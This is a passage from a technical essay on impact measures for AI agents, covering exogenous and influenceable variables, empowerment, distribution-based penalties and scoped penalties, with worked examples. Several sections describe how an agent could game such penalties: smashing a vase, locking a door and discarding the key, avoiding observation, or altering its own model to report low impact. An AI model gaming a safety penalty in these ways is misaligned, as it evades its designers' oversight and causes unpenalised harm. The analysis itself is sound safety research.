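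The factored equation avoids this by covering every state. This can be too broad, because a model may contain states that will never occur, such as one in which someone has removed a permanent bolt from the door. Trimponias and Dietterich meet a related problem when they test for exogenous variables using data. For tasks that restart from a fixed state, they delete from the model any state that no policy can reach from there. The same rule suits an impact measure, where a variable would count if the agent can influence it from some state reachable from the start. Recomputing the list of these variables at every step would be a mistake, because the vase would drop off the list as soon as the robot broke it.

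The time horizon matters because effects take time to travel along the arrows. With a horizon of one step, the robot can influence only the door. With two steps, it can also influence the vase, and with three, the carpet underneath if the vase holds water. When every arrow takes one step, the designer can find the influenceable variables for a horizon of H steps by stopping the marking after H rounds. In a model with n variables, n rounds are enough, since each round before the last marks at least one new variable.

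Trimponias and Dietterich give an example with three variables and a horizon of two steps. One variable has an arrow from a member of the endogenous group, so the group fails the one-step equation. But no action has time to affect that variable before the process ends, so for their purpose it is safely exogenous. A designer of an impact measure should be more careful, because an action can cause harm after the task ends. If the robot opens the door on its last step, the wind may later break the vase. The horizon should therefore depend on how long harm takes to appear, not on how long the task lasts.

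However, over a very long horizon, an agent can influence almost every variable. The robot uses electricity, power stations produce emissions when they generate it, and emissions affect the weather. In a diagram that includes those links, the weather is influenceable.

Which variables an agent can influence also depends on its action set. If somebody bolts the door so that none of the robot's actions can move it, both the door and the vase become exogenous. If the robot instead loses only the ability to push the door open, it can still influence the vase, because holding the door shut lowers the chance of breakage from 0.04 to 0. Being able to prevent other causes from changing a variable is thus enough to influence it. For the same reason, the sushi dish in the gridworld restaurant would be in scope even if the agent could only rescue it from the customer, not destroy it.

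Adding an action cannot make an influenceable variable exogenous, because the old actions still have their different effects. Extending the horizon or including more starting states cannot either. But an agent that gains internet access or a spending account needs a new analysis, because it may now be able to influence variables that it could not before.

### A small trader and a reservoir

Applications rarely come with a clean split, and Maran and colleagues discuss two cases in which the line is hard to draw.

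The trader holds some shares and some cash. When it buys *a* shares, its holding changes from *u* to *u* + *a* and its cash falls by *a* times the price. A negative *a* represents a sale. The model treats the price as exogenous on the grounds that a small investor's trades do not move the market. Yet the reward in the trading experiment includes a cost for temporary market impact, even though the agent's trades do not change the price variable. This cost grows with the square of the number of shares traded in one interval. Selling 100 shares at once therefore incurs ten times the impact cost of selling 10 in each of ten intervals, since 100² is 10,000 and 10 × 10² is 1,000.

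Maran and colleagues justify this arrangement with a 2001 result by Almgren and Chriss, who showed that under mild assumptions one can account for price impact in the reward and leave it out of the price's dynamics. For training a trader this works, because the agent still loses the right amount of money. For an impact measure it does not. Other people may trade at the altered price, and the state contains no record that the agent altered it. The designer would have to restore the effect with an equation such as

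price′ = price + k·a + noise

If k is not zero, an arrow runs from the action to the price, so the agent can influence the price. How much this matters depends on the size of the trades. The action set in the general trading example includes every whole number of shares, so only the budget limits the size of the agent's trades. With a pension fund's budget, the same agent could move the price a good deal.

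In the reservoir example, the operator releases an amount of water a, and the water level l changes according to

l′ = l + q − a

where q is the net natural inflow, which combines rainfall, evaporation and other environmental effects. Maran and colleagues treat q as exogenous but acknowledge a difficulty. Evaporation depends on the area of the water's surface, which can depend on the level. The arrows then run from the action to the level and from the level to the net inflow, so the marking procedure reaches q in its second round. Their answer is that q is exogenous when the reservoir has roughly vertical walls and evaporation is negligible compared with the inflow from tributaries.

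Vertical walls keep the surface area constant, so the water level cannot affect evaporation through surface area. If the walls slope but evaporation is negligible, the level still has this effect, but it is small. Suppose that lowering the water in a reservoir with sloping banks shrinks its surface from 10 to 8 square kilometres, and that 5 millimetres evaporate each day. The daily loss falls from 50,000 to 40,000 cubic metres. The difference of 10,000 is 0.2 per cent of the flow from a river that brings in 5 million cubic metres a day, but 10 per cent of the flow from a stream that brings in 100,000.

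The difficulty arose because q combines evaporation, which the operator can influence, with rain and river water, which are exogenous on the timescale of the task. The designer can avoid the approximation by splitting q into an influenceable variable and an exogenous one.

The customers in the earlier examples are harder to divide this way. Sinclair and colleagues describe requests for virtual machines as independent of the agent's decisions only "to a first-order approximation". Assigning one machine badly does not directly change the next request, but customers who get slow service for months may leave. In the phone network, losing customers could raise the controller's reward, because fewer people would have slow connections. This could give the controller an incentive to drive customers away, which is a separate issue from its ability to do so.

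In reinforcement learning, treating such variables as exogenous may slightly reduce the agent's reward. In an impact measure, it would leave out any harm the agent does through them, which is a reason to include doubtful cases. But a designer who includes every doubtful case will also count effects as slight as the motor warming the air.

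## How much influence an agent has

In a chaotic environment, where small differences in state grow rapidly, an agent can influence almost every variable. The weather is chaotic in this sense. Naiff and Goel give the example of a person lifting a finger. The movement alters the weather, the weather delays a conception by a few seconds, and a child with different genes is born. A rule that counted every variable an agent can influence, however slightly, would make a household robot responsible for the weather and for who is alive in a hundred years.

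A single equation shows how fast the growth can be:

x′ = 2x mod 1

The state x is a number between 0 and 1. Each step doubles it and drops the whole-number part, so 0.7 becomes 0.4. Suppose the agent can nudge x once, by 10^−6. Every later step doubles the gap between the nudged and the undisturbed state. The gap is about 0.001 after 10 steps and 0.52 after 19, and another doubling would make it larger than the range of x.

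In a chaotic environment, an impact measure that compares the actual state with a baseline state will record a large change whatever the agent does. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the agent will do nothing unless the designer lowers the penalty weight, and that a weight low enough to let it act also leaves it free to do real damage, because the measure doesn't distinguish damage from chaotic change. The problem is mild if only rare acts, such as firing a weapon, set off large changes, but serious if walking across the room does. It also gets worse as the agent gets better at prediction, since an agent that can't foresee its effect on the weather expects no penalty for it.

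Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, describe an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, partly because of this he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They argue that the breakfast should still count as low impact, because many minor events could have swung such a close election. To classify the breakfast this way, a designer needs a measure of how much influence an agent has.

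### Empowerment

The best-known candidate is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into its future state:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S_T | s)

Here s is the current state, A is a sequence of T actions, S_T is the state after them, and p(a) is a probability distribution over action sequences. The mutual information I is the amount by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the resulting state:

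I(A; S_T | s) = H(S_T | s) − H(S_T | A, s)

The entropy H measures uncertainty in bits. For example, a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The formula treats the environment as a communication channel, with the agent's actions as the input and the later state as the output.

In a deterministic environment, the actions fix the outcome, so the entropy of the outcome given the actions is zero. The entropy of the outcome itself is largest when every reachable outcome is equally likely, so empowerment is log₂ of the number of distinguishable outcomes. Suppose a robot on a grid can step to any of the four neighbouring squares or stay put. Its 25 two-step action sequences lead to only 13 different squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.7 bits. In a corner it can reach only 6 squares, and its empowerment falls to 2.6 bits.

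Noise lowers the figure because it makes outcomes harder to tell apart. Suppose the outcome is y = g·u + noise, where u is the agent's input, the gain g is the factor by which the environment magnifies it, and the noise has a normal distribution with variance N. If the average of u² is at most P, known as the input power, then

E = ½ log₂(1 + g²P/N)

With a gain of 2 and an input power of 1, empowerment is 1.16 bits when the noise variance is 1 and 0.16 bits when it is 16. A yes-or-no test gives the same answer in both cases. The input power must be limited because the mutual information between continuous variables would otherwise have no upper bound, as Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017) point out in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*.

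Empowerment for linear systems can be computed from the controllability Gramian, the matrix that also gives the least energy needed to reach a state. For a single variable, g² is 1 divided by the energy needed to move that variable by one unit. Moving the cart in the earlier example took an energy of 0.8 over three steps, so with P and N both equal to 1, the robot's empowerment over the cart is ½ log₂(1 + 1/0.8), or 0.58 bits. Moving the wind, which the robot seemed able to influence only because of an error in the estimated model, took an energy of about 217,000. The robot's empowerment over the wind is therefore about three millionths of a bit, which a designer could safely ignore.

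In the chaotic map, an agent's empowerment also depends on how precisely it knows x. Suppose the agent can choose any nudge between 0 and 10^−6, and someone reads the state 20 steps later to the nearest hundredth. If the agent knows x exactly, it can pick any of 100 readings, so its empowerment is 6.6 bits. If it knows x only to within 10^−3, the state after 20 steps is almost evenly spread over the whole range whichever nudge it chooses, and its empowerment is less than a thousandth of a bit. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) explains why using a linear approximation, in which the environment amplifies random disturbances by the same factors as the agent's actions.

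The same paper relates empowerment to a restricted form of Lyapunov exponents, the standard measure of how fast small differences grow. The restricted form covers only the directions in which the agent can push. In a simulation, an agent received no reward and moved towards states of higher empowerment. Its motor was too weak to lift a pendulum directly, so it swung the pendulum back and forth for about 13 seconds and then balanced it upright, where a small push has the most effect. A penalty on empowerment should instead keep an agent away from such tipping points.

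### Potential and effective empowerment

Klyubin's definition fixes the whole action sequence in advance. Philippe Capdepuy later let the agent react to what it observes. This requires a different formula, because the agent's actions can then carry information about events they do not cause. For example, the robot that shuts the windows when the barometer falls does not cause the rain, but its actions carry information about it. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) describes Capdepuy's solution, directed information. At each step, it counts only what the actions so far add to a prediction of the next observation, given all the earlier observations. Shutting the windows adds nothing to the prediction of rain, since the barometer reading already predicted it.

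Capdepuy also separated the control an agent could have from the control it exercises. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls these potential and effective empowerment. Potential empowerment is the maximum defined above, except that the paper replaces fixed action sequences with "skills", which are ways of behaving that respond to the state. Effective empowerment is the mutual information that a particular set of skills achieves when each skill is equally likely. A hiker on a mountain peak has high potential empowerment because many trails lead down, and a hiker who takes a different trail each time also has high effective empowerment.

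An impact penalty could use either potential or effective empowerment. Ji and colleagues trained an agent to seek states of high potential empowerment in a small grid where a key opens some of the squares. The agent fetched the key and went to the middle of the area the key had opened. A penalty on potential empowerment would discourage the agent from fetching the key, even for a harmless use. A penalty on effective empowerment could miss harmful actions. If an agent presses the same button every time, its choice carries no information, so its effective empowerment is zero even if the button floods a valley.

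### Objections to penalising empowerment

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, considered penalising an agent's empowerment. They would prefer, for example, that a cleaning robot not bring water into a room of delicate electronics, even if it had no plan to use the water there. But they concluded that this would not work as it stands, because empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its environment rather than how large its effects are.

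Empowerment can understate or overstate how much an agent affects its environment. A button that cuts the power to a million houses adds at most one bit to the agent's empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. A dimmer with 64 settings on a single lamp adds six. If the agent were penalized for empowerment and had to give up one of them, it would give up the dimmer. Empowerment can also be too high. If somebody writes down everything the agent does, its empowerment is at its maximum because the notes preserve every detail of its actions, even if nothing else changes.

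Ji and colleagues prove a formal counterpart for continuous states. For any number of skills and any distance ε, however small, there is an environment in which all those skills lead to distinguishable outcomes within ε of one another. Empowerment can therefore grow without limit even while the outcomes stay within ε of one another. If the reward changes only gradually with the state, the choice between those skills barely affects it.

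Amodei and colleagues also pointed out that penalizing empowerment can give an agent a reason to destroy things. A robot standing next to a vase can break it or leave it whole, and this choice adds one bit to the robot's empowerment. Breaking the vase removes that choice, which lowers the robot's empowerment and therefore its penalty.

Rewarding empowerment instead of penalising it would protect the vase, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that it would also encourage interference. In their sushi restaurant example, the agent would keep more options open by taking the dish before the customer could eat it. They suggest penalising only a fall in empowerment relative to the baseline, but note that this would miss some side effects. For example, if a robot breaks a vase while unlocking a cupboard, it loses the choice of whether to break the vase and gains the choice of whether to open the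 cupboard, so its empowerment is unchanged. Relative reachability would capture the loss of the intact vase, because it measures which states the agent can still reach.

Empowerment also depends on the time horizon. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) objects that the designer's choice of horizon is arbitrary and that changing it can make empowerment jump. If the robot needs ten steps to reach and press the button, its measured control over the million houses rises from zero to one bit when the horizon increases from nine steps to ten.

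Amodei and colleagues left it to later researchers to find a variant without these faults, but were encouraged that a quantity this simple could capture such a general notion of influence.

### Comparing distributions instead of trajectories

Armstrong and Levinstein answered the breakfast problem by asking which changes someone could have predicted in advance. The designer compares the probabilities of all futures in the actual and baseline cases, rather than comparing one actual future with one baseline future. Lindner and colleagues based their own proposal on this idea, and when they wrote in 2021 they knew of no impact measure built this way.

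This can work well for the chaotic map. Suppose the starting value of x is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of width 10^−3. A nudge of 10^−6 shifts the interval by a thousandth of its width. The distributions with and without the nudge differ only in a sliver at each end, and each sliver holds a probability of 10^−6/10^−3 = 0.001. Their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, is therefore 0.001.

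This distance can't grow over time, because any later event, such as "x is above 0.9 after 19 steps", corresponds to some set of starting values, and the nudge changes the probability of any such set by at most 0.001. After 19 steps, a nudged trajectory differs from its undisturbed counterpart by about half the range, while the two distributions differ by about 0.0005. By this measure, the nudge has a small effect at every horizon, and so does the breakfast, provided nobody could have known in advance which food would favour which candidate.

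The result depends on how much the agent knows about the starting value:

| Width of the interval containing x | Largest possible distance after a nudge of 10^−6 |
|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 0.001 |
| 10^−4 | 0.01 |
| 10^−5 | 0.1 |
| 10^−6 or less | 1 |

Armstrong and Levinstein consider this an advantage of the method because it helps to separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones. An agent that knows x to within 10^−9 can steer the system with tiny nudges, so it is reasonable to hold it responsible for where the system goes. But if the probabilities come from the agent's own model, the agent can lower its penalty by not observing the system closely. Naiff and Goel describe a more serious version of this problem, in which the agent alters its model to predict a low impact when the real impact is high. They found little research on it. A designer could avoid the problem by computing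 the penalty from a separate model that the agent cannot change, but would then have to decide how much information to give that model.

### Coarse-grained features

A designer who compares distributions must also choose how finely to describe each outcome. Armstrong and Levinstein compare worlds in which the AI was switched on with worlds in which it was not. If each world is described in full detail, none can belong to both groups, because it either contains a running AI or doesn't. The two distributions then don't overlap, so the distance between them is at its maximum even if the AI does nothing. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is infinite for the same reason.

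Their list of billions of features, V, avoids this by describing each world coarsely, for instance by the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same values on the list count as the same. The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any one list:

R = max over V of | P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X) |

The features are included because an AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them, so they need not matter in themselves. No one has to measure them, since the AI only estimates their probabilities. The designer must leave out anything that directly reveals whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use, but may include the whole country's electricity use if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

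Taking the maximum over single lists makes this a weak test. Suppose there are 30 yes-or-no features, and without the AI each is independently as likely to be yes as no. There are then about a billion possible lists, each with a probability of about one in a billion. If the AI forces one feature to be yes, half of the lists double in probability and the other half become impossible, but no list's probability changes by more than about one in a billion. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes, is 0.5. The formula would detect an AI that steered the world towards one particular list, but it would miss one that shut down the Shanghai stock exchange if the other features were uncertain enough. Armstrong and Levinstein do say that softer versions of the maximum might work as well.

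Coarse features do not solve the problem of chaos by themselves. Suppose the designer records only whether x is in the upper or lower half of its range. After 19 steps, a nudge of 10^−6 has changed even this one-bit description for 95 per cent of starting values. Lindner and colleagues make the same point about the weather, a coarse feature that still responds to small disturbances. They add that an advanced AI might predict better by replacing the designer's features with finer ones of its own, and the designer would then lose control over the level of detail. In the map, averaging over the unknown starting value keeps the measured effect small.

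### A slightly likelier catastrophe

An action can be dangerous even if it barely changes the distribution over states. In the chaotic map, the nudge gives a total probability of 0.001 to states that were previously impossible. If those states are disasters that would each kill a million people, the expected number of deaths rises by 1,000, but the total variation distance is only 0.001. An agent that is certain to move a cup from one shelf to another changes the distribution by the maximum of 1, so its penalty is a thousand times larger.

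A designer may also ignore all distances below some threshold, since the agent could otherwise hardly move. But if the agent then takes 1,000 actions that each carry an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63 per cent, even though no single action crosses the threshold. Armstrong and Levinstein worry about a similar case, in which a series of AIs each have a low impact but together have a large one.

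Measuring ratios of probabilities instead of differences does not help much. A disaster whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand becomes a thousand times more likely, but so does a trivial event with the same change in probability, such as a particular pattern of dust on the floor. The distributions contain no information about which of the two matters.

Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals does take severity into account. The designer collects a large set of utility functions, which score outcomes by how good they are, and tries to cover nearly everything people care about. The penalty is the largest change that switching on the AI makes to any function's expected value. If one function gives the disaster a score of minus a million and everything else zero, a one-in-a-thousand risk of the disaster changes that function's expected value by 1,000, and the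 cup no longer comes first. The designer would not need to know which function is correct, as long as the set includes one that scores the disaster as bad.

However, this makes the penalty very sensitive to errors in small probabilities. Lindner and colleagues note that it usually doesn't matter if a robot changes the weather by moving around, but it would matter if the robot caused a hurricane. Suppose that moving around has no real effect on the chance of a hurricane, but the robot's estimate of that effect is wrong by one in a million. If a hurricane scores minus ten million, the robot expects a penalty of 10 for crossing the room. Because the formula takes the largest difference over all the functions, errors in different functions do not cancel out, and a broader set makes a large error more likely. The robot may then stay where it is, as it would have if the designer had compared trajectories.

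## Limiting an impact penalty to what the agent can influence

A designer who knows that a robot cannot cause hurricanes can leave hurricanes out of the measure, and the robot's errors about them then have no effect on its penalty. A scoped penalty does this for every variable outside the agent's influence. Let V be the set of influenceable variables, which the designer finds with the rank test in a linear system or by following arrows from the action in a decision process. The penalty adds up the deviations over V alone:

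d_V(s_t, b) = Σ_{i in V} w_i · | s_t^i − b^i |

Here s_t^i is the value of variable i at time t, b^i is its value in the baseline, and the weight w_i puts metres and degrees on a common scale. The agent's reward becomes R_spec(s_t) − λ · d_V(s_t, b). This formula is an illustration, not a published proposal. The calculations and proofs that follow are original unless a source is cited.

### A robot, a cart and the wind

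In the linear system from the rank test, both the robot and the wind move the cart, but the robot cannot affect the wind. Suppose the system starts at (p, c, w) = (0, 0, 10), where p is the robot's position, c the cart's position and w the wind's strength. The robot applies the inputs 1, 0 and −1.

| Step | Robot acts | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 10) | (0, 0, 10) |
| 1 | (1, 2, 9) | (0, 2, 9) |
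| 2 | (1, 4.3, 8.1) | (0, 3.8, 8.1) |
| 3 | (0, 6.42, 7.29) | (0, 5.42, 7.29) |

With all weights equal to 1, the penalty on the final state depends on the baseline and the scope as follows:

| Baseline and scope | Robot | Cart | Wind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state, all variables | 0 | 6.42 | 2.71 | 9.13 |
| Starting state, wind excluded | 0 | 6.42 | – | 6.42 |
| Inaction, all variables | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
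| Inaction, wind excluded | 0 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

The robot moved the cart by 1.00, and the wind moved it the other 5.42. Excluding the wind from the starting-state measure removes the 2.71 by which the wind itself dropped. The measure still includes the 5.42 because the robot can influence the cart and the formula doesn't account for what moved it.

This gives the robot a reason to interfere. If it does nothing, its scoped penalty is 5.42. If it applies the inputs −5.42, 0 and 5.42, it cancels the wind's effect, so the cart ends where it began and the penalty is zero. Even if somebody had put a sail on the cart so that the wind would take it across a yard, the robot would hold it back, much as the agent in the sushi restaurant took the dish.

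Even removing the 2.71 changes less than the totals suggest. The wind drops by that amount whatever the robot does, so it adds the same amount to the penalty for every three-step plan and doesn't affect which is best. The 2.71 does matter if the robot can choose when to stop. With a penalty at every step, finishing after two steps instead of three would avoid it, which gives the robot a reason to rush.

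Excluding the wind also matters if the measure is not a plain sum, because a large change in the wind can make the penalty much less sensitive to what the robot does. Suppose the designer uses straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squares, and the cart stands in a sheltered spot. If the wind has changed by 10, pushing the cart by 1 raises the penalty from 10 to only about 10.05. With the wind excluded, the same push raises it from 0 to 1.

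The wind could not affect the cart's term under the stricter split that Efroni and colleagues use, because their exogenous variables never affect the rest of the state. The robot system satisfies their equation if the designer records c + 2w in place of c. That quantity goes from 20 to 21, so the scoped penalty from the starting state is 1.00, the same as under inaction. But this result requires that nothing else in the influenceable part moves by itself. For example, a robot that can stop a clock can influence its hands, which move away from their starting position regardless of the weather.

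### Why scoping is redundant with an exact baseline

An exact inaction baseline comes from rerunning the environment from the same starting state, replacing the agent's actions with no-ops and keeping the outcome of every chance event the same. Krakovna and colleagues came close to this with the perfect no-op model in their experiments.

In such a rerun, the exogenous variables x follow an equation of the form

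x′ = f(x, ξ)

where ξ stands for the chance events. The equation contains no action and no influenceable variable. Both runs start with the same x and use the same ξ, so they agree on x after one step, and therefore after two, and so on. The deviation of every exogenous variable is zero at every step, and leaving out a zero changes nothing. The argument doesn't use any special property of the no-op, so it also covers stepwise inaction and any other reference policy.

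Relative reachability needs a separate check because it averages over states instead of adding up variables. In the room with two vases, breaking one makes two of the four states unreachable, so the penalty is 1/2. If the state description also includes the season, and the task is too short for the season to change, there are 16 states, but the agent could only ever reach four of them. Breaking a vase still makes two states unreachable, so the penalty falls to 2/16, or 1/8. Scoping would restore the 1/2, but so would multiplying λ by four, and neither changes which of two actions has the larger penalty.

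Limiting the penalty to variables the agent can influence can hide a harmful change if the designer compares probabilities instead of single runs. Suppose half of all days are wet and a garden sprinkler runs only on dry days. A robot rewires it to run only on wet days. The sprinkler is on with probability 0.5 both before and after, so a measure that ignores the weather records no change, even though the lawn dies. The designer should compare the sprinkler's probabilities separately for wet and dry days, then average the differences. The probability changes by 1 on both kinds of day, so the distance is 1, the maximum. The measure should not penalise changes in exogenous variables such as the weather, but it must still condition on them when comparing the variables the agent can influence.

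### Auxiliary goals that depend only on exogenous variables

In attainable utility preservation (AUP), an auxiliary goal adds nothing to the penalty if its reward g(x), such as one point for every sunny hour, depends only on exogenous variables. The proof is by induction on the number of steps left.

With no steps left, the agent can collect nothing, so the value of the goal is zero in every state. Suppose that with h steps left the value is some function V_h(x) of the exogenous variables alone. With h + 1 steps left, the value of taking action a is

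Q_{h+1}(e, x, a) = g(x) + γ · Σ_{x′} p(x′ | x) · V_h(x′)

The right-hand side contains neither a nor the influenceable variables e, so all actions have the same value and V_{h+1} again depends only on x. By induction, this holds for every h. It also holds for an unlimited horizon because γ is below 1 and g is bounded. Therefore Q(s, a) = Q(s, no-op), and the goal's term in the penalty is zero.

The key step is a proof by Dietterich and colleagues that the value of the exogenous part of a reward does not depend on the policy. The proof also covers goals that add an exogenous part to an influenceable one, since the exogenous part cancels in the subtraction. A goal such as sunshine entering through open blinds doesn't separate into such a sum, and it stays in the penalty because the robot can shut the blinds.

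Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the sum of the Q_i(s, no-op), so an exogenous goal changes the penalty even though the agent cannot influence that goal. Suppose one auxiliary goal is worth 10 while the vase is whole and 0 once it breaks. With only that goal, the penalty for breaking the vase is 10/10 = 1. Adding a sunshine goal worth 10 in a dull week and 30 in a fine one reduces the penalty to 10/20 = 0.5 in the dull week and 10/40 = 0.25 in the fine one. The designer can avoid this by leaving out exogenous goals or by using another scale that Turner and colleagues suggest, the penalty of some mild action, to which exogenous goals contribute nothing.

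The proof also assumes that the agent keeps collecting reward whatever it does. This assumption fails in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, where the agent can end the episode. Whether the episode is still running is a state variable that the agent influences, and even the sunshine goal depends on it. The same applies to an off switch that stops the agent from collecting reward.

### Noisy baselines

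A designer often cannot rerun the actual day, so they simulate a new one with different weather. Two independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ differ by 2σ/√π on average, or about 1.13σ. An impact measure that is not limited to what the agent can influence adds this difference to the penalty for every exogenous variable, even if the agent does nothing.

Let the wind in the cart example follow w′ = 0.9w + ε, where ε is random with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After three steps, a robot that has not moved at all has the following average penalty, to two decimal places:

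| Baseline and scope | Wind | Cart | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh wind, all variables | 1.77 | 0.48 | 2.26 |
| Fresh wind, wind excluded | – | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Recorded wind, all variables | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Scoping removes most of the spurious penalty. The rest arises because a different wind has carried the cart to a different place, and this remaining penalty distorts the robot's incentives. If the robot pushes the cart by 1, the cart's average term rises only from 0.48 to 1.03, so the push adds 0.54 to the penalty instead of 1.00.

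The wind's own term has the same average whatever the robot does, so it mainly harms learning. With 100 independent exogenous variables of standard deviation 1, the terms add up to about 113 on average, with a standard deviation of about 8.5 across trials. If the true penalties of two actions differ by 1, an agent would have to try each action about 580 times to reduce the standard error of its estimate of the difference to 0.5. Scoping removes this noise. Dietterich and colleagues show that dropping an exogenous part of the reward lowers their bound on the number of trials if its variance exceeds minus twice its covariance with the rest of the reward. This condition fails only if the exogenous part tends to cancel variation in the rest, in which case removing it slows learning.

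Replaying the recorded wind, as in the last row of the table, is better than scoping because it also corrects the cart. Replay is valid because the wind would have been the same whatever the robot did. *Exploiting Action Impact Regularity and Exogenous State Variables for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) relies on this kind of known structure to reason about untried actions from recorded data. It also allows actions to slightly affect the recorded part of the state, which makes replay only approximately correct.

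To replay the wind, the designer must know how the cart responds to it. The designer only needs to know that the robot does not affect the wind to use scoping, so scoping remains useful where there is no good simulator.

### Tasks with no safe no-op

A self-driving car can crash if it does nothing. Lindner and colleagues point out that this is true even if it does nothing from the start, when it takes over from a human driver, because the car is already moving in the starting state.

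If a penalty covers only what the agent can influence, the designer can measure change from the starting state instead of from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. For a self-driving car, an unrestricted penalty would count changes in the traffic ahead, the daylight and the weather against the car. The restricted penalty leaves these out, although traffic can be left out only if other drivers don't react to the car. It then covers mostly the car and its contents. Spilled coffee counts in full because the car is no longer compared with the crash that would follow if it did nothing. But if a passenger drinks the coffee, the penalty also counts the empty cup against the car.

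A reference action other than the no-op avoids this. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out a reward of this kind for decisions such as whether to operate on a patient:

R_t(a) = Y_t(a) − β · HR(X_t; a, a′)

Y_t(a) is the outcome of action a at time t, X_t is the patient's current condition, and HR is the rate at which a does harm relative to a reference action a′. The weight β serves the same purpose as λ. The designer either specifies a′ in advance or takes it from a baseline policy. For an early-stage patient, a natural choice of a′ would be a less invasive treatment than surgery.

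Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as the baseline for the car, but they note that this kind of baseline is hard to define without reference to the task. If a designer has such a baseline and can simulate it exactly, the exogenous variables take the same values in both runs, so limiting the penalty to what the agent can influence is again redundant.

### The closest experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment with a penalty whose scope depends explicitly on controllability. The closest is *Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025), which restricted a side-effects penalty to some state variables for a different reason. The goal was for an agent to learn skills, such as picking up a particular tool, that each change one variable and leave the others alone. Each skill was rewarded for controlling its target variable and penalized for changes in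 all the others, measured from the state in which the skill began.

In one of Colaço Carr and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent gathers resources in a field with three delicate plants, which it destroys if it walks over them. The agent first learned a set of skills, then received a reward for collecting all the resources and reaching a corner. The reward did not depend on the plants. They trained each agent 50 times. Agents that had learned their skills with the penalty tended to leave the plants intact, while agents whose skills came from the original methods, or from DUSDi, a rival method, destroyed plants while collecting the reward. In a second gridworld, the agent had to fetch treasure without tracking mud about, and it failed when they set the penalty weight to zero.

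DUSDi penalises the information that a skill carries about the variables it is not meant to change. Colaço Carr and colleagues object that a robot arm could avoid this penalty by knocking over a cup of coffee in every skill, because the fallen cup would then carry no information about which skill the arm used. A penalty on the change itself would still penalise knocking over the cup.

These results support penalising chosen variables directly, but they don't test limiting the penalty to what the agent can influence. The agent's own moves caused every change in the three gridworlds, so there were no outside changes to exclude and no one else to interfere with. This makes the starting state a good baseline there. The experiments also used a weighted straight-line distance, which a large exogenous change would have dominated, as the storm did in the cart example.

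Limiting the penalty to what the agent can influence doesn't exempt the changes its task requires. If the robot's task is to move the cart, the cart is influenceable, so the penalty discourages moving it. Colaço Carr and colleagues avoid this by leaving the target variable out of the penalty. A designer could likewise penalize changes only to influenceable variables that the task isn't meant to change. However, the agent may then overshoot on the target without penalty.

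### When to compute the scope

A designer can compute V, the list of what the agent can influence, once at deployment, or have the agent's software recompute it in every state. Recomputing accounts for abilities the agent gains later, but it also lets the agent shorten the list.

Suppose a robot has moved a vase from a table to the floor. Under a starting-state baseline, the vase adds 1 to the penalty at each step while it is on the floor and would add 2 at each step if smashed. With a fixed scope and twenty steps remaining, the total penalty is 20 for leaving the vase on the floor and 40 for smashing it. With a recomputed scope, a smashed vase drops out of scope and adds nothing. If the software uses the scope from just before each action, the smashed vase adds 2 once. In both recomputed cases, smashing the vase gives a lower penalty than leaving it on the floor.

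The robot can also remove variables from the penalty by giving up its ability to influence them. It might open a window in a room full of loose papers, lock the door behind it and drop the key down a drain. When the wind scatters the papers an hour later, the penalty doesn't include the change because the robot can no longer affect the papers.

A fixed scope prevents these tricks but can miss abilities the agent gains later. Even if it covers every state the robot can reach, it leaves out whatever the designer's model lacked, such as a new gripper or a password someone gives the robot.

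One compromise is to let the scope of the penalty grow but never shrink. At each step, the software adds any variables that the agent has become able to influence. It should compare each new variable with its value when it was added, or the agent will be penalized for changes that happened before it could affect them. Under a starting-state baseline, the natural drift of every added variable also counts toward the penalty, which gives the agent a reason not to acquire new powers. That may be welcome when the robot comes across a password, but it would apply equally to a tool that the designer wants it to have.

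Hao-Hsuan Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, fixes the scope by contract. Chen, a researcher in risk management and insurance, proposes that software agents pay a charge for each risky action before they take it. The contract lists the external parts of the state that count, such as financial ledgers, databases, messages to third parties and security permissions. An action is "side-effect-bearing" if it meets two conditions:

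- Taking it gives at least one listed component different probabilities for its next value than a null action would.
- The agent cannot freely and immediately reverse the change by itself, within time and cost limits that the contract sets.

People write the list, so its scope reflects what they care about. The first condition then tests whether each action influences the listed items, but only one step ahead. Suppose an agent edits a scratch file that is not on the list, and that night a script reads the file and deletes customer records. No listed component changes in the first step, so the agent receives no penalty for the edit, even though it led to the deletion.

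The second condition is almost the opposite of two-way control, since it penalizes the robot for breaking the vase but not for opening a door it can easily close. But this means an agent can delete a file without penalty if it could restore the file at once, even though it may never do so.

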